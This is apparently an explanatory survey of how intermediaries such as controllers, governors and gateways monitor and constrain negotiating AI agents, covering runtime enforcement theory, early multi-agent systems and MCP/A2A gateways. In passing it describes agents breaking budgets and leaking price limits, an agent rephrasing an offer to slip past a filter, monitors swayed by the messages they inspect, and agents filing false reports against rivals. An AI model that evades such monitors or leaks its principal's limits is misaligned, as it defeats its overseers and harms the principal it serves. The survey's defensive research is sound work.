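# Monitoring and intervening in negotiations between AI agents through intermediaries

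## What an intermediary between negotiating agents can see and do

An *agent* is a program that pursues a goal for someone, such as negotiating a price, and chooses its own messages and actions. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*, and the agent on the other side is its *counterpart*. An *intermediary* is any third party through which the agents' messages, offers or deals pass, such as a small program on a company's network or the operator of a market. Because an intermediary works on what the agents send each other, it doesn't need access to their code, so it appeals to anyone who wants some control over agents that somebody else built.

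Suppose two agents are negotiating over a phone with a list price of $1,000. The buyer's principal will pay at most $800, and the seller's principal will accept no less than $600. These are the principals' *price limits* (economists also call them reservation prices), and each agent has good reason to hide its principal's limit. The buyer's agent opens at $650, the seller's agent answers $900, and they move towards each other's price. Any price between $600 and $800 leaves both principals better off than no deal, and their gains add up to $200.

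*Efficiency* is the share of the possible joint gain that the parties achieve. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, write it as a ratio,

Eff(ô) = Σ vᵢ(ô) / Σ vᵢ(o*),

where vᵢ(ô) is what the actual outcome is worth to party i and o* is the outcome with the highest total. If no deal counts as zero, haggling over a single price scores 1 with a deal and 0 without. Intermediate values appear once there is more to settle. Suppose delivery by Friday would cost the seller $10 and is worth $60 to the buyer. The possible gain is then $250, and a deal that leaves Friday delivery out reaches 80% of it.

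The ratio does not depend on who gains. At $850 the seller is $250 ahead and the buyer is $50 behind, but the total is still $200, so the deal scores a perfect 1. The deal violates *individual rationality*, the condition that nobody ends up worse off than with no deal. An intermediary that tracked only efficiency would not catch overpayment, the mistake a buyer fears most.

Agents do make that mistake. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine language models bargain with each other, each as both buyer and seller, over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and real estate. They gave the buyer's agent one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost, and told it to reject any price above that budget. Averaged over the five levels, buyers broke their budgets in 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) of cases.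 (Zhu and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 also passed 10%, but their table lists 6.25%.) No model overspent at the two highest levels, so the average rates for the three lower levels are higher. Sellers sold below cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of cases. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), Stanford HAI's short account of the study, describes an iPhone purchase in which the principal wanted to spend $500 and the agent agreed to $900.

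Other losses occurred without any agent breaking a limit. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when bargaining against itself; when a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, it took in 7% to 14% less. Some buyers disclosed a generous budget early, and the seller then anchored on that number, sometimes above the list price. Some pairs haggled until they reached the experiment's 30-round cap. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less hard, and average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets.

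These are simulations with untuned prompts and wholesale costs estimated by GPT-4o, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are not a forecast for agents built today. Even among these models, though, better negotiators were not consistently better at obeying a limit. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall but still broke the budget in 2.73% of cases, several times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Using a better agent is therefore not an obvious substitute for checking what it agrees to. GPT-4o was already acting as an intermediary in the experiment, reading every round, extracting the current price and judging whether the parties had agreed. If it had also had the buyer's budget and the authority to hold back an acceptance, comparing the price with the budget would have prevented every overspend.

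### The channel

An intermediary can read agents' messages more easily if they share a common format, and two open protocols supply one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Under A2A, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its abilities, another agent sends it messages, and both track the state of a shared task. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation (2025) that June. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts it and reports more than 150 supporting organisations. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents need not share their thoughts, plans or tools. An intermediary on an A2A connection can therefore read an offer but has to guess at the reasons for it.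 Albayaydh and Zhao point out that both protocols standardise transport and discovery but do not assess whether a deal is fair or disastrous. They propose a layer that checks each message against negotiation rules before delivery.

### Powers and positions

An intermediary has at most three powers. It can *observe*, which means reading messages, keeping an audit log and raising an alarm. It can *modify* by rewriting or adding messages. It can *block* by withholding a message or ending the negotiation.

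An intermediary needs different powers to handle the different failures in the phone market. To stop a buyer's agent from accepting a price of $850, it must be able to block messages and must know that the buyer's limit is $800. To remove the sentence in which a buyer's agent reveals its budget, it must be able to modify messages. To end a deadlock, it only needs to count rounds and close the talks. A buyer's agent that settles too early is harder to catch, because every message it sends is permissible. Its mistake is failing to make other offers before settling, and only someone who compares many negotiations would notice the pattern.

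How much an intermediary knows depends largely on where it is placed. An intermediary beside one agent sees everything that agent exchanges with every counterpart. The agent's own principal usually runs it, so the principal can trust it with the price limit. Designers of early multi-agent systems put their controllers there. An intermediary between two agents sees both sides of one conversation, but neither principal has an obvious reason to tell it their price limit. If both did, it could immediately work out whether any deal was possible, but a leak would ruin the bargaining position of whichever side it exposed. An intermediary that held both limits would have to be a *trusted third party*, one that both sides rely on to keep secrets or apply rules correctly.

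At a shared hub, such as a company gateway or a marketplace, an intermediary sees many negotiations at once. It can notice that five supposedly competing sellers move their prices together, which an observer of a single pair could not establish. A fault at the hub also affects everyone who trades through it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, gives an example from the Agent Commerce Protocol, a scheme for payments between agents. The protocol holds the money and the goods in escrow while a separate "evaluator" agent judges whether the goods match the terms. Buyer and seller no longer need to trust each other, but an attacker who takes control of the evaluator can cheat either of them.

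Wherever the intermediary sits, its powers depend on *complete mediation*, which means that every interaction passes through it. This is hard to arrange because an agent that negotiates over A2A may pay through a tool it reaches over MCP, and may also have an email account. A monitor on the A2A connection would see the negotiation but miss the purchase. The agents must also be unable to tamper with the monitor's records and rules. This is harder to ensure if the monitor is a language model, because the messages it inspects can also influence its behavior.

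### Three meanings of "without altering the agents"

Vendors and researchers like to promise control "without altering the agents". The phrase covers three different claims.

The weakest claim of non-interference is that nobody changes the agent's code, model weights or prompt. A stronger claim is *transparent enforcement*, in which messages that obey the rules arrive with their meaning unchanged and the intermediary intervenes only when a rule is broken. The strongest claim is that the agents act exactly as they would without an intermediary.

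An intermediary can change how agents behave without changing their code. We can treat an agent as a fixed function f that takes the history h of everything it has received and returns its next message, f(h). Leaving the agent's code alone keeps f fixed, but the intermediary can still change h. If it rejects an offer of $850 and returns an error notice, the agent has a different history h′, and f(h′) may be quite different from f(h). The agent might lower its offer, give up, or write "eight hundred and fifty" in words to see whether that gets through. The counterpart's history changes too, because it was expecting an answer and didn't get one. It may take the silence as firmness and cut its price.

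Transparent enforcement does better, since it leaves h alone for as long as everyone obeys the rules. Even so it falls short of the claim about conduct. Checking takes time, and a delay may be part of what an agent notices. A principal may also tell the agent that someone is reading along, and then the knowledge sits in h from the first round. (An agent that samples its words at random needs a probability distribution in place of a single message, but the argument is the same.)

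People do not always want an intermediary to leave the agents' conduct unchanged. If an intermediary deletes the buyer's budget from a message, the purpose is to get the seller's agent to make a different offer. Anyone who claims that an intermediary improves outcomes without changing behaviour needs to explain where the improvement comes from. The claim that conduct stays the same is at least coherent for an intermediary that only observes, and one could test it by comparing observed and unobserved negotiations.

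### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security has a theory of how much an observer can enforce by watching a program from outside. The theory predates language models by two decades, and it applies well to AI agents because it doesn't depend on why a program acts as it does.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow the steps of a running system and can intervene only by terminating it when the next step would break the rule. Schneider modelled the monitor as a *security automaton*, a set of states with permitted moves between them. Each step of the system is an input to the automaton, and the step goes ahead if the automaton has a move for that input from its current state. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the system.

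Schneider showed that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Three requirements lead there:

- The rule must judge each run by itself, with no reference to other runs that might have occurred.
- Once a partial run has broken the rule, no continuation may repair it, because the monitor cannot see the future and has to act on what has happened so far.
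- Every violation must show itself after a finite number of steps.

The rule "The buyer's agent never offers more than $800" passes all three tests, but "The buyer's agent never reveals its limit" fails the first. Whether an offer of $790 reveals the limit depends on what the agent would have offered had the limit been $900, and the monitor sees only the run that took place. Security researchers treat this as a problem of information flow. A monitor can prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as allowing only offers from a schedule that the principal fixed without regard to the limit, but such a rule also blocks much else and leaves the agent little room to negotiate. Searching messages for the number 800 is easier and catches the crudest disclosures, but the agent can still reveal its limit in other ways.

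Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, asked what changes when a monitor can do more than stop the run. They modeled a monitor as something that transforms one sequence of actions into another, and distinguished four types. A *truncation automaton* can only halt the run, like Schneider's monitors. A *suppression automaton* can also drop individual actions and let the run continue. An *insertion automaton* can halt the run or add actions, but not drop them. An *edit automaton* can drop and add actions, so it can also replace them.

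They held all four to two standards. *Soundness* requires that everything the monitor lets out obeys the rule. *Transparency* requires that a run which already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. Soundness alone is not enough, because a monitor that never emits anything can be sound. Transparency is hard to apply to agents that write in ordinary language, because someone has to decide when two messages mean the same thing. "I could perhaps stretch to $700" and "Offer: $700" name the same price, but a seller's agent might well answer them differently.

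The two standards also do not limit how far a monitor may change a run that breaks the rule, as *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) notes. For example, a monitor that changes an offer of $850 to $800 is sound, but so is one that changes it to $1.

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies these ideas to text that a language model streams in pieces, with a check before each piece is released.

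### One trace, four monitors

Suppose the buyer's agent from the opening example sends offers of $700, $850 and then $780. The second is a mistake, $50 above the buyer's limit. An intermediary on the buyer's side applies a rule that no offer above $800 may be sent. To keep the comparison simple, the agent makes the same three offers whatever response it gets, although a live agent would react to each response.

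| Monitor | What the seller's agent receives | How things stand afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | $700 | Talks over |
| Suppression | $700, $780 | Talks open; the offer of $850 never arrived |
| Insertion | $700, $800 | Talks over, with $800 as the buyer's last offer |
| Edit | $700, $800, $780 | Talks open; the buyer seems to have backed down from $800 |

The truncation automaton passes $700 and halts at $850. This protects the buyer but loses a deal at $780 that both principals would have welcomed. The suppression automaton drops the $850 offer and continues. The insertion automaton can't drop the $850 offer and must not pass it on, so the most it can do is insert its own offer, here $800, and then halt. The edit automaton replaces $850 with $800 and passes the next offer unchanged. It could also have dropped the $850 offer, as the suppression automaton did.

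All four are sound on this trace. They are also transparent, since each would have passed a run of $700 and $780 unchanged. The formal standards therefore don't distinguish them, but their commercial effects differ widely. The two that keep the talks open also create a new problem, because the parties no longer share one history. The buyer's agent's history shows an offer of $850. If the seller's agent replies "I accept your $800", the buyer's agent receives an acceptance of an offer it never made. Unless the intermediary reports its edit or keeps translating between the two versions, the agents may end up with different versions of what they agreed. Notifying the buyer's agent would clear this up, but it would also reveal the filter's exact limit.

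The $800 in the last two rows may also be a problem, because it is the buyer's price limit, which the agent was supposed to hide. A monitor that lowers every excessive offer to the buyer's maximum reveals that maximum to any seller who can provoke such an offer. The monitor can avoid this by dropping the message or replacing it with a repeat of the previous offer.

### Why no monitor can promise a deal

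A principal might want a more ambitious rule, that every negotiation ends in a deal. This is a *liveness property*, meaning that any negotiation so far could still continue in a way that satisfies it. After 30 rounds without agreement, the parties could still agree in the 31st. A monitor sees only a finite trace, so it can never establish that the rule has been broken. If it halts the talks anyway, it guarantees that they end without a deal. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing, so a monitor that can only halt the seller cannot guarantee delivery.

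Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for runs that eventually end, a monitor called an edit automaton can enforce any property whose validity an algorithm can check. It withholds every action, signals to the monitored program that the actions went through, and releases them together once they form a valid run. In their example, customers at a market take apples and pay for them, and the monitor withholds the taking until the payment appears, then releases both. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), they extended the method to many rules about runs that never end, including "whoever does anything must eventually perform an audit", provided that doing nothing also counts as obeying.

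The trick fails in a negotiation. The monitor would hold every offer until a deal was complete, but the seller's agent cannot answer an offer it has not received, so no deal forms and the monitor releases nothing. The rule is still satisfied because, to the outside world, the negotiation never began. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this limit with email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send the message. For interactive settings, their 2003 report has a stricter standard, which requires the monitor to pass on each valid action before it considers the next. Where the agents may send anything in any order, all four types of monitor can meet that standard only for safety properties, and the ability to edit actions does not let a monitor enforce any additional rules.

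The remaining option is for the intermediary to forge an acceptance on behalf of a stubborn agent, but it might lack the signing key that makes an acceptance binding. Even with the key, it needs a price that both principals can accept, and sometimes there is none. At the lowest budget level in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the buyer's maximum was 20% below the seller's cost, so any forced deal would have broken at least one principal's limit, and the right outcome was for both agents to walk away.

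An intermediary can guarantee that the talks end. Zhu and colleagues enforced a rule that the negotiation closes with no deal after thirty rounds without agreement. This rule limits steps rather than time, which matters because Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a maximum number of steps by stopping the system in time, but cannot enforce a maximum number of seconds, since the clock keeps running after the system stops. An intermediary can therefore prevent the seller's agent from sending a thirty-first message, but it cannot make the agent answer within a minute and can only close the talks when the minute is up.

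## Controllers placed beside each agent in early multi-agent systems

In the 1990s, researchers on multi-agent systems expected agents from different makers to meet and trade over networks. No maker could inspect the others' code, so nobody could count on every agent to follow the rules. A central server could check every message, but it would become a bottleneck as the number of agents grew. Two research groups instead put a small program beside each agent and sent the agent's messages through it. *Law-Governed Interaction* (Minsky and Ungureanu, 2000), from Rutgers University, described a general mechanism for this, known as LGI. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona developed *electronic institutions*, which model a whole marketplace and its procedures.

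### A law and its controllers

In LGI, a group of agents interacts under one explicit set of rules, the *law*. Each agent has a *controller*, a separate process that relays the agent's messages and applies the law to them. The controller also keeps a *control state*, a list of facts about its agent such as a role or a remaining budget. The agent has no direct access to this list. The same controller program can apply any law loaded into it.

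When agent x sends message m to agent y, four things happen:

1. The message reaches x's controller, which registers the event "sent".
2. The controller evaluates the law for that event and x's current control state. The result is a *ruling*, a list of operations such as "subtract 1 from the budget" and "forward the message".
3. If the ruling includes forwarding, the message goes to y's controller, which registers the event "arrived".
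4. This second controller evaluates the same law with y's control state. Its ruling may update that state and deliver the message to y.

A ruling can also replace the message with a different one or change the sender's name on it. If the ruling is empty, the message goes no further. A controller can therefore do everything that an edit automaton can. Controllers also respond when a deadline falls due or an operation fails, for example because the recipient's machine is down.

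Under LGI, a program had to address its controller through an interface that came with Moses, the software that implements LGI, so its programmer had to know about the controller. Minsky and Ungureanu were still working on a version in which the operating system would intercept ordinary messages, mainly so that they could apply laws to off-the-shelf software.

### A budget law in three messages

Minsky and Ungureanu's main example protects a database from overload. Each client has a budget, and each query costs one unit. A *regulator* hands out units, and clients can pass them on to each other. The law has five rules:

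- **R1.** The regulator may send "giveBudget(v)" to any client.
- **R2.** A client with at least v units may send "moveBudget(v)" to another client. The sender's controller subtracts v units and forwards the message as "giveBudget(v)".
- **R3.** When "giveBudget(v)" arrives, the recipient's controller adds v units and delivers the message.
- **R4.** A client with a positive budget may send a query. Its controller subtracts one unit and forwards the query.
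- **R5.** The database's controller delivers every query that arrives.

Suppose there are two clients, A and B, who both start with nothing.

| Message | Sender's controller | Recipient's controller | A's budget | B's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator to A: giveBudget(1) | Forwards it | Adds 1, delivers | 1 | 0 |
| A to B: moveBudget(1) | Subtracts 1, forwards giveBudget(1) | Adds 1, delivers | 0 | 1 |
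| A to database: query | Drops it | Receives nothing | 0 | 1 |

If B sent the same query, it would go through and leave B with nothing.

The transfer from A to B shows why a message passes through two controllers. Only A's controller has A's budget, and only B's controller has B's. When "giveBudget(1)" arrives, B's controller adds a unit without checking that A had one to give. This is safe only if A's controller has already subtracted that unit from A's budget. If A's controller applied a different law that forwarded the message without subtracting the unit, A could create budget out of nothing.

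LGI guards against this with a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the text of the law. Two different laws will almost certainly have different hashes. A's controller attaches the hash of its law to every message it forwards, and B's controller accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own law.

The hash shows when a controller has loaded the wrong law, but someone could still rewrite a controller to attach the right hash and ignore the law. Minsky and Ungureanu deal mainly with accidental violations, such as bugs. They guard against deliberate cheating by requiring an authority to certify the controllers and the machines they run on, and by requiring controllers to sign the messages they exchange. Agents that bargain for rival principals would need these stronger measures.

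An agent could also bypass its controller and send messages directly to the database. LGI does not force anyone to use it, but if the database accepts only messages sent under the law, clients must use LGI to get data. This restriction provides complete mediation, but only for access to that database.

### Rules about one agent and rules about the group

An agent's controller handles every message the agent sends or receives under the law, so it can enforce rules that depend only on that history. It needs the current message and one stored number to enforce "never offer more than $800", and a counter to enforce "make at most 30 offers". Neither rule depends on another agent's state, so the controller doesn't need to consult a central server.

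Giving each agent its own controller makes LGI easier to scale. Minsky and Ungureanu assume that a controller needs 1 millisecond per event and a central coordinator needs 2 milliseconds per message. The central coordinator therefore becomes congested at 500 messages per second, however many agents there are. With n agents, each with its own controller, and traffic spread evenly, the limit is 500n messages per second. An overactive agent would slow every agent that shared a central coordinator, but under LGI it congests only its own controller, which slows that agent and perhaps those it talks to.

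Some rules about the group can be turned into rules about individuals. A cap on the total load on the database applies to all clients together, but the budget law enforces it locally, because only the regulator can issue units and transfers never create new ones. Units may sit idle, however, with clients that don't need them, so Minsky and Ungureanu add an *obligation*. When a client receives units, its controller starts a ten-second timer, which restarts with each query. If the timer runs out, the controller returns the client's whole budget to the regulator.

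Minsky and Ungureanu say that obligations can ensure liveness properties, which may seem to contradict the limits on monitors described earlier. The controller can ensure that the budget is returned because it holds the budget and doesn't need the agent's cooperation. But it could not use a timer to make two agents agree on a price.

A rule such as "the phone goes to the highest bidder" cannot be divided up like the budget, because whether a bid wins depends on all the other bids. LGI can collect the bids with a law that reroutes every message to one designated agent, which acts as a central coordinator. Minsky and Ungureanu use this construction to show that LGI can enforce any policy a central coordinator can. However, the coordinator is again a bottleneck, and it learns every bid. LGI still has one advantage, because its controllers can stop agents from flooding the coordinator by limiting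 how often each one writes to it.

### What the controllers cost

Minsky and Ungureanu measure the delay from control by *relative overhead*, the extra time control adds to a message divided by the time the message would take without it. They calculate most of their figures from assumed times: 100 milliseconds for a message over a wide-area network, 5 over a local network, 0.1 between two processes on one machine, and 1 for each evaluation of the law.

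If each controller runs on its agent's machine, a message needs two evaluations and two short hops, which add 2.2 milliseconds. This increases delivery time by about 2% over a wide-area network and 40% over a local one. A central coordinator increases it by about 100% over a wide-area network and 140% over a local one, mainly because each message makes two network trips instead of one.

The assumed millisecond per event was a forecast for faster software, while the existing controller took about 3.5 milliseconds. With that figure, the same formula gives a relative overhead of about 0.07 over a wide-area network and 1.4 on a local one, where control would more than double the time a message takes. A central coordinator slowed in the same proportion would have an overhead of 2.4 on the local network, so local control would still add less delay, but that delay no longer seems small.

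In another test, one controller on a 296 MHz Sun computer processed 290 to 390 events per second, with 3,000 events per run and between one and ten clients. Throughput peaked at five clients and was less than 10% lower at ten.

The overhead of 0.02 applies only when principals can trust each other not to tamper with the controllers on their own machines. Two companies whose agents bargain with each other would probably lack that trust. For such cases, Minsky and Ungureanu recommend controllers that a trusted authority maintains elsewhere on the internet. Each message then makes three long trips, and the overhead rises to about 2, twice that of a central coordinator. A delay of 200 milliseconds matters little if an agent takes several seconds to compose an offer. The loss of privacy may matter more, because the authority's controllers would handle every message and might store price limits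 in their control states.

### Scenes, roles and governors

Electronic institutions specify much more of a conversation than LGI, which was designed to constrain one without specifying all of it. D'Inverno, Luck and colleagues (2012) explain the idea in *Communicating Open Systems* through a Spanish fish market, where sellers deliver fish, buyers register, an auction takes place and the parties settle up. Each activity is a *scene*, a meeting with its own protocol. Agents take part in *roles*, such as buyer or auctioneer, and the protocol lists what each role may say at each point. A network of permitted routes connects the scenes, so that a buyer has to register before bidding. The agent decides whether to bid and how much.

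*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presented software that can run any institution from a written specification. The software represents a scene as a graph whose nodes are the states a conversation can be in and whose arrows are the permitted moves. A move is either a message of a certain form or the expiry of a time limit, and it may carry a condition. In the paper's example, a double auction in which both buyers and sellers make offers, a condition might be that a buyer may accept only the lowest offer of the round.

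Each agent in AMELI communicates with the others only through its own *governor*, which passes its messages to a *scene manager*. The scene manager checks whether each message is permitted, given the protocol and what the participants have said so far. If it is, the scene manager updates the state of the scene and sends the message to the recipients' governors, which deliver it. Otherwise, the sender's governor reports the failure and the reason to the sender. In a demonstration, a buyer named BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at €18. The bid broke a condition in the specification, so the scene manager rejected it and BIGWire's governor reported the failure.

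Governors resemble LGI's controllers, but the decision about a message depends on a record that the whole scene shares. A scene manager can therefore apply rules about the group, such as the one about the lowest offer, that a controller with only its own agent's history could not. Each trade has its own scene manager as central coordinator, and AMELI can spread the managers over several machines. Esteva and colleagues say this makes the system scalable, but they report no timings to compare with LGI's.

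### Preventing a move or penalising it

AMELI stopped BIGWire's bid before any other trader received it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) uses the term *regimentation* for making a violation impossible in this way. The alternative is to let the violation happen, detect it and penalise it.

Preventing a violation requires software that can recognise a forbidden message before it is sent. This is easy for a price limit, and worth doing because a binding acceptance at too high a price may be impossible to undo. Prevention does not work when the violation is a failure to act. In AMELI's auction, for example, a buyer who accepts an offer must pay. The buyer's governor records this obligation and deletes it after payment, but it cannot force the buyer to pay. The institution can only penalise non-payment, for example by taking the buyer's deposit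 or excluding the buyer from later auctions. LGI's ten-second timer imposes a small penalty of this kind, and does so reliably because the controller already holds what it takes away from the agent.

Penalties are also better suited to rules that require judgement. For example, it may not be clear whether a seller's agent misled a buyer about a phone's condition until the phone arrives. But by then the harm is done, and a penalty deters only an agent or principal with something to lose. Exclusion does little to deter a seller that can return the next day under a new name.

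Detection can also be unreliable when it depends on reports from competing agents. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) considers a system in which agents report each other's violations. The simplest version removes every agent that is reported, and a removed agent earns nothing from then on. Because the agents compete for a limited total reward, each has a motive to report an innocent rival. The paper also explores more robust mechanisms. An intermediary that penalises agents based on their competitors' reports needs a way to check those reports, and an audit log of the messages would help.

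### The objection that governors are too heavy

Schumacher and Ossowski (2006), in *The Governing Environment*, objected that a governor for every agent "puts a heavy computational burden on the infrastructure". Their more important objection was that intermediary agents are an unnatural way to design a service that belongs to the surrounding system. They proposed putting the rules into the *environment*, meaning the shared software that carries messages, stores data and offers services to the agents.

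In this design, the environment generates an event whenever something happens in it, and laws are reactions to those events. Events include messages, an agent's arrival, access to a file and the end of a time period. One law might encrypt all messages from one class of agents. Others could withdraw an agent's access to a service when its time runs out, or send arriving agents elsewhere when a space is full.

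The strongest argument for this design is that it can cover more of an agent's behaviour. A governor in an electronic institution filters what its agent says, whereas a law in the environment can also cover what the agent does with shared data and services. The rules would apply to a buyer's agent both when it negotiates by message and when it pays through a separate service, provided that the messaging and payment services belong to the same environment, which they often wouldn't on the open internet.

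The argument about computational load is weaker. Schumacher and Ossowski give no measurements, and some computer still has to evaluate the rules after they move into the environment. Minsky and Ungureanu's test, in which one slow computer handled ten clients with little loss of speed, suggests that the load can be light, at least for simple laws. AMELI's governors may have needed more computation, since they ran a general rule engine to keep track of obligations. The two designs also overlap. One of Schumacher and Ossowski's examples of a rule-governed environment is Law-Governed Linda, an earlier system that Minsky helped to design, and it attaches a controller to every process.

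### What reappears in 2026

Several designs for language-model agents have the same parts. A *sidecar* is a program that runs beside an agent and intercepts its calls. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) uses sidecars to enforce policies on agents whose internals are closed, and manages the policies separately, much as LGI separates the law from the controllers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes sidecars that apply local policies, such as removing personal data, and forward calls to a central gateway, which applies policies that span several agents. The guide assigns budgets to the gateway, although LGI's example shows that a budget can also be divided and enforced locally.

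Counters and closed routes also reappear in recent systems. *MAGIQ* (2026) limits how many sessions one agent may open with another and how many messages it may send. *Mandato* (2026), a proxy for MCP traffic, keeps counters for quotas. The tool servers behind it accept connections only from the proxy, just as the database accepted only messages sent under the law. Unlike LGI in 2000, Mandato requires no changes to the agents, since an operator only has to point them at a different address.

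*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) includes policies that depend on an agent's earlier steps. It also uses a hash, but for a different purpose than LGI, whose hash confirms that two controllers apply the same law. In the newer design, a policy engine detects whether an agent has changed since registration by comparing the hash of its current definition, including its prompts and tools, with the one on record.

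Scenes most closely resemble negotiation formats. *LLM-X* (2026) has a gateway that checks whether offers, acceptances and rejections follow a fixed structure. Albayaydh and Zhao specify the roles and legal moves of a negotiation but let the agents choose their concessions. Such structure matters more now than it did in 2004. AMELI could reject a bid for 0 units because the quantity had its own place in the message, whereas a language model may put the quantity in the middle of a paragraph.

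Some of these similarities reflect direct influence. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) cites AMELI as a system that enforced rules independently of the agents' internal workings. *Institutional AI* (2026), which uses "governance graphs" against collusion, discusses electronic institutions among its predecessors. The sidecar designs were probably influenced more by cloud computing, where companies already used sidecars to manage traffic between ordinary services.

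Neither the old systems nor the newer ones can control everything an agent does. Minsky and Ungureanu note that LGI governs only the exchange of messages and cannot respond to changes inside an agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly warns that gateways cannot apply policies to an agent's reasoning, to what it reads from its memory or to code it runs in a sandbox.

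## Company gateways for agent traffic

A company that runs hundreds of agents can send all their traffic through one gateway instead of placing a controller beside each agent. Its security staff then maintain one set of rules and read one log. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend a gateway as a single place to enforce access rules, inspect content and keep records. All three work for software vendors, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea.

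### One offer on its way through

Suppose the company's buying agent offers $780 for a phone to a seller's agent at another firm. The gateway handles the offer in five steps:

1. It checks who sent the message. The agent presents a credential, such as a signed token, and the gateway looks up which agent the token belongs to.
2. It checks whether this agent may do this. The policy might let it negotiate with approved suppliers and offer up to $800 per phone.
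3. It inspects the content. Ordinary software can check the format and search for card numbers, while a language model may have to judge free text.
4. It forwards the message, unless one of the checks gave it a reason to block, edit or hold it.
5. It logs the sender, the recipient, the decision and the reason.

The seller's reply goes through the same steps, except that the company did not issue the other agent's credential and has to rely on whoever did.

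The gateways in *LLM-X* check each agent's token and limit how many messages it sends. A separate "policy engine" sets whether the buyer's side picks an offer as soon as a valid one arrives, after a limited wait, or once every offer is in. This setting can change who wins, so whoever controls it has more influence than someone who only checks formats.

In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) used 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks to test how much the policy check in step 2 matters for agents that use tools over MCP. With no checks on the agents' actions, all 18 attacks succeeded. With checks on ownership and message headers, plus prompts that an operator always approved, 11 succeeded. When the operator declined every high-risk prompt, only 3 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 14 of the legitimate tasks. A gateway that compared each call with a list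 of grants, each naming an agent, an action and a resource, stopped all 18 attacks and let the agents complete all 25 tasks. The gateway itself determined which resource each call would touch.

Liu built the attacks and the gateway around the same eight security properties, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Strict grants also interfered with useful work. In a later test with live models and no attack, agents completed their task in 68 of 69 sessions without a gateway and 60 of 68 with one.

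Liu also found that the grants did not stop an agent from putting a secret into an ordinary message to a permitted recipient. This gap matters a great deal in negotiation, where a buying agent could tell the seller's agent, a permitted recipient, "we can go up to $800." A stricter rule stopped the leak by blocking everything an agent tried to send out after it had read a secret, but it also blocked harmless notes. Under such a rule, a buying agent that had read its own price limit could never make an offer.

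### What A2A and MCP leave to the gateway

Errico and colleagues point out that MCP specifies how messages travel but does not enforce authentication or access control. It added support for a standard login method only in March 2025, and that support is optional. They cite a search by the security company Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication. According to Liu, the July 2026 revision of MCP requires each request to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, but information about who the client is remains optional and unverified. A gateway therefore has to establish the sender's identity separately from the message.

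Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, compared five protocols against six requirements for governing groups of agents. Three of the requirements (structured debate, voting and a record of dissent) concern agents that make decisions together, and a gateway can do without them. It does need the other three:

| Requirement | MCP | A2A | What a gateway has to add |
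|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: rules for admitting and removing agents | Absent | Partial | A register of permitted agents |
| Human escalation: rules for when a person decides | Absent | Absent | A list of cases that wait for approval |
| Audit: a tamper-evident log that allows a full reconstruction | Partial | Absent | A log that the agents cannot change |

Some protocol features partly fill these gaps. An MCP server can ask the user for input during a task, but the protocol doesn't specify which decisions need a person. An A2A extension attaches tracking numbers to messages but doesn't protect the records from tampering. Products can supply what the specifications lack, and Kang and Diponegoro mention that Amazon's AgentCore service offers authorisation and audit logs. But if every company adds its own version, the logs on the two sides of a negotiation may be hard to compare. An A2A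 extension could supply a common version, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one for governance.

### Rule checks add little delay

Liu measured delay on a real MCP server by having an agent read a file and write a copy. Without a controller, the median time was 2.28 milliseconds. A gateway-style list of grants added 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds. HCP, Liu's own controller, which keeps a detailed record of every task, added 0.26 milliseconds in one series of runs and 0.31 in another. In a separate test, the median request to a GPT model took 4.6 seconds, roughly 15,000 times as long as the delay from HCP.

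These figures are for agent-to-tool traffic on a single computer, so they leave out the network trip to a gateway elsewhere. For traffic between agents, *LLM-X* reports average delays of 1 to 3 milliseconds with five agents and 5 to 7 with twelve, in short runs under its most lenient policy. Those agents were simple scripts, each run had only three calls for offers, and the study made no comparison without the gateway. Neither study shows what happens under heavy load. Still, if an agent takes seconds to write an offer, a few milliseconds to check it against fixed rules would add little to the delay.

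### What it costs to have a model read the messages

Checks made by a language model cost far more, because a second model must process the first one's input and output. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated their cost by sampling 1,000 exchanges from real traffic and counting the tokens (pieces of text) each classifier would process. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

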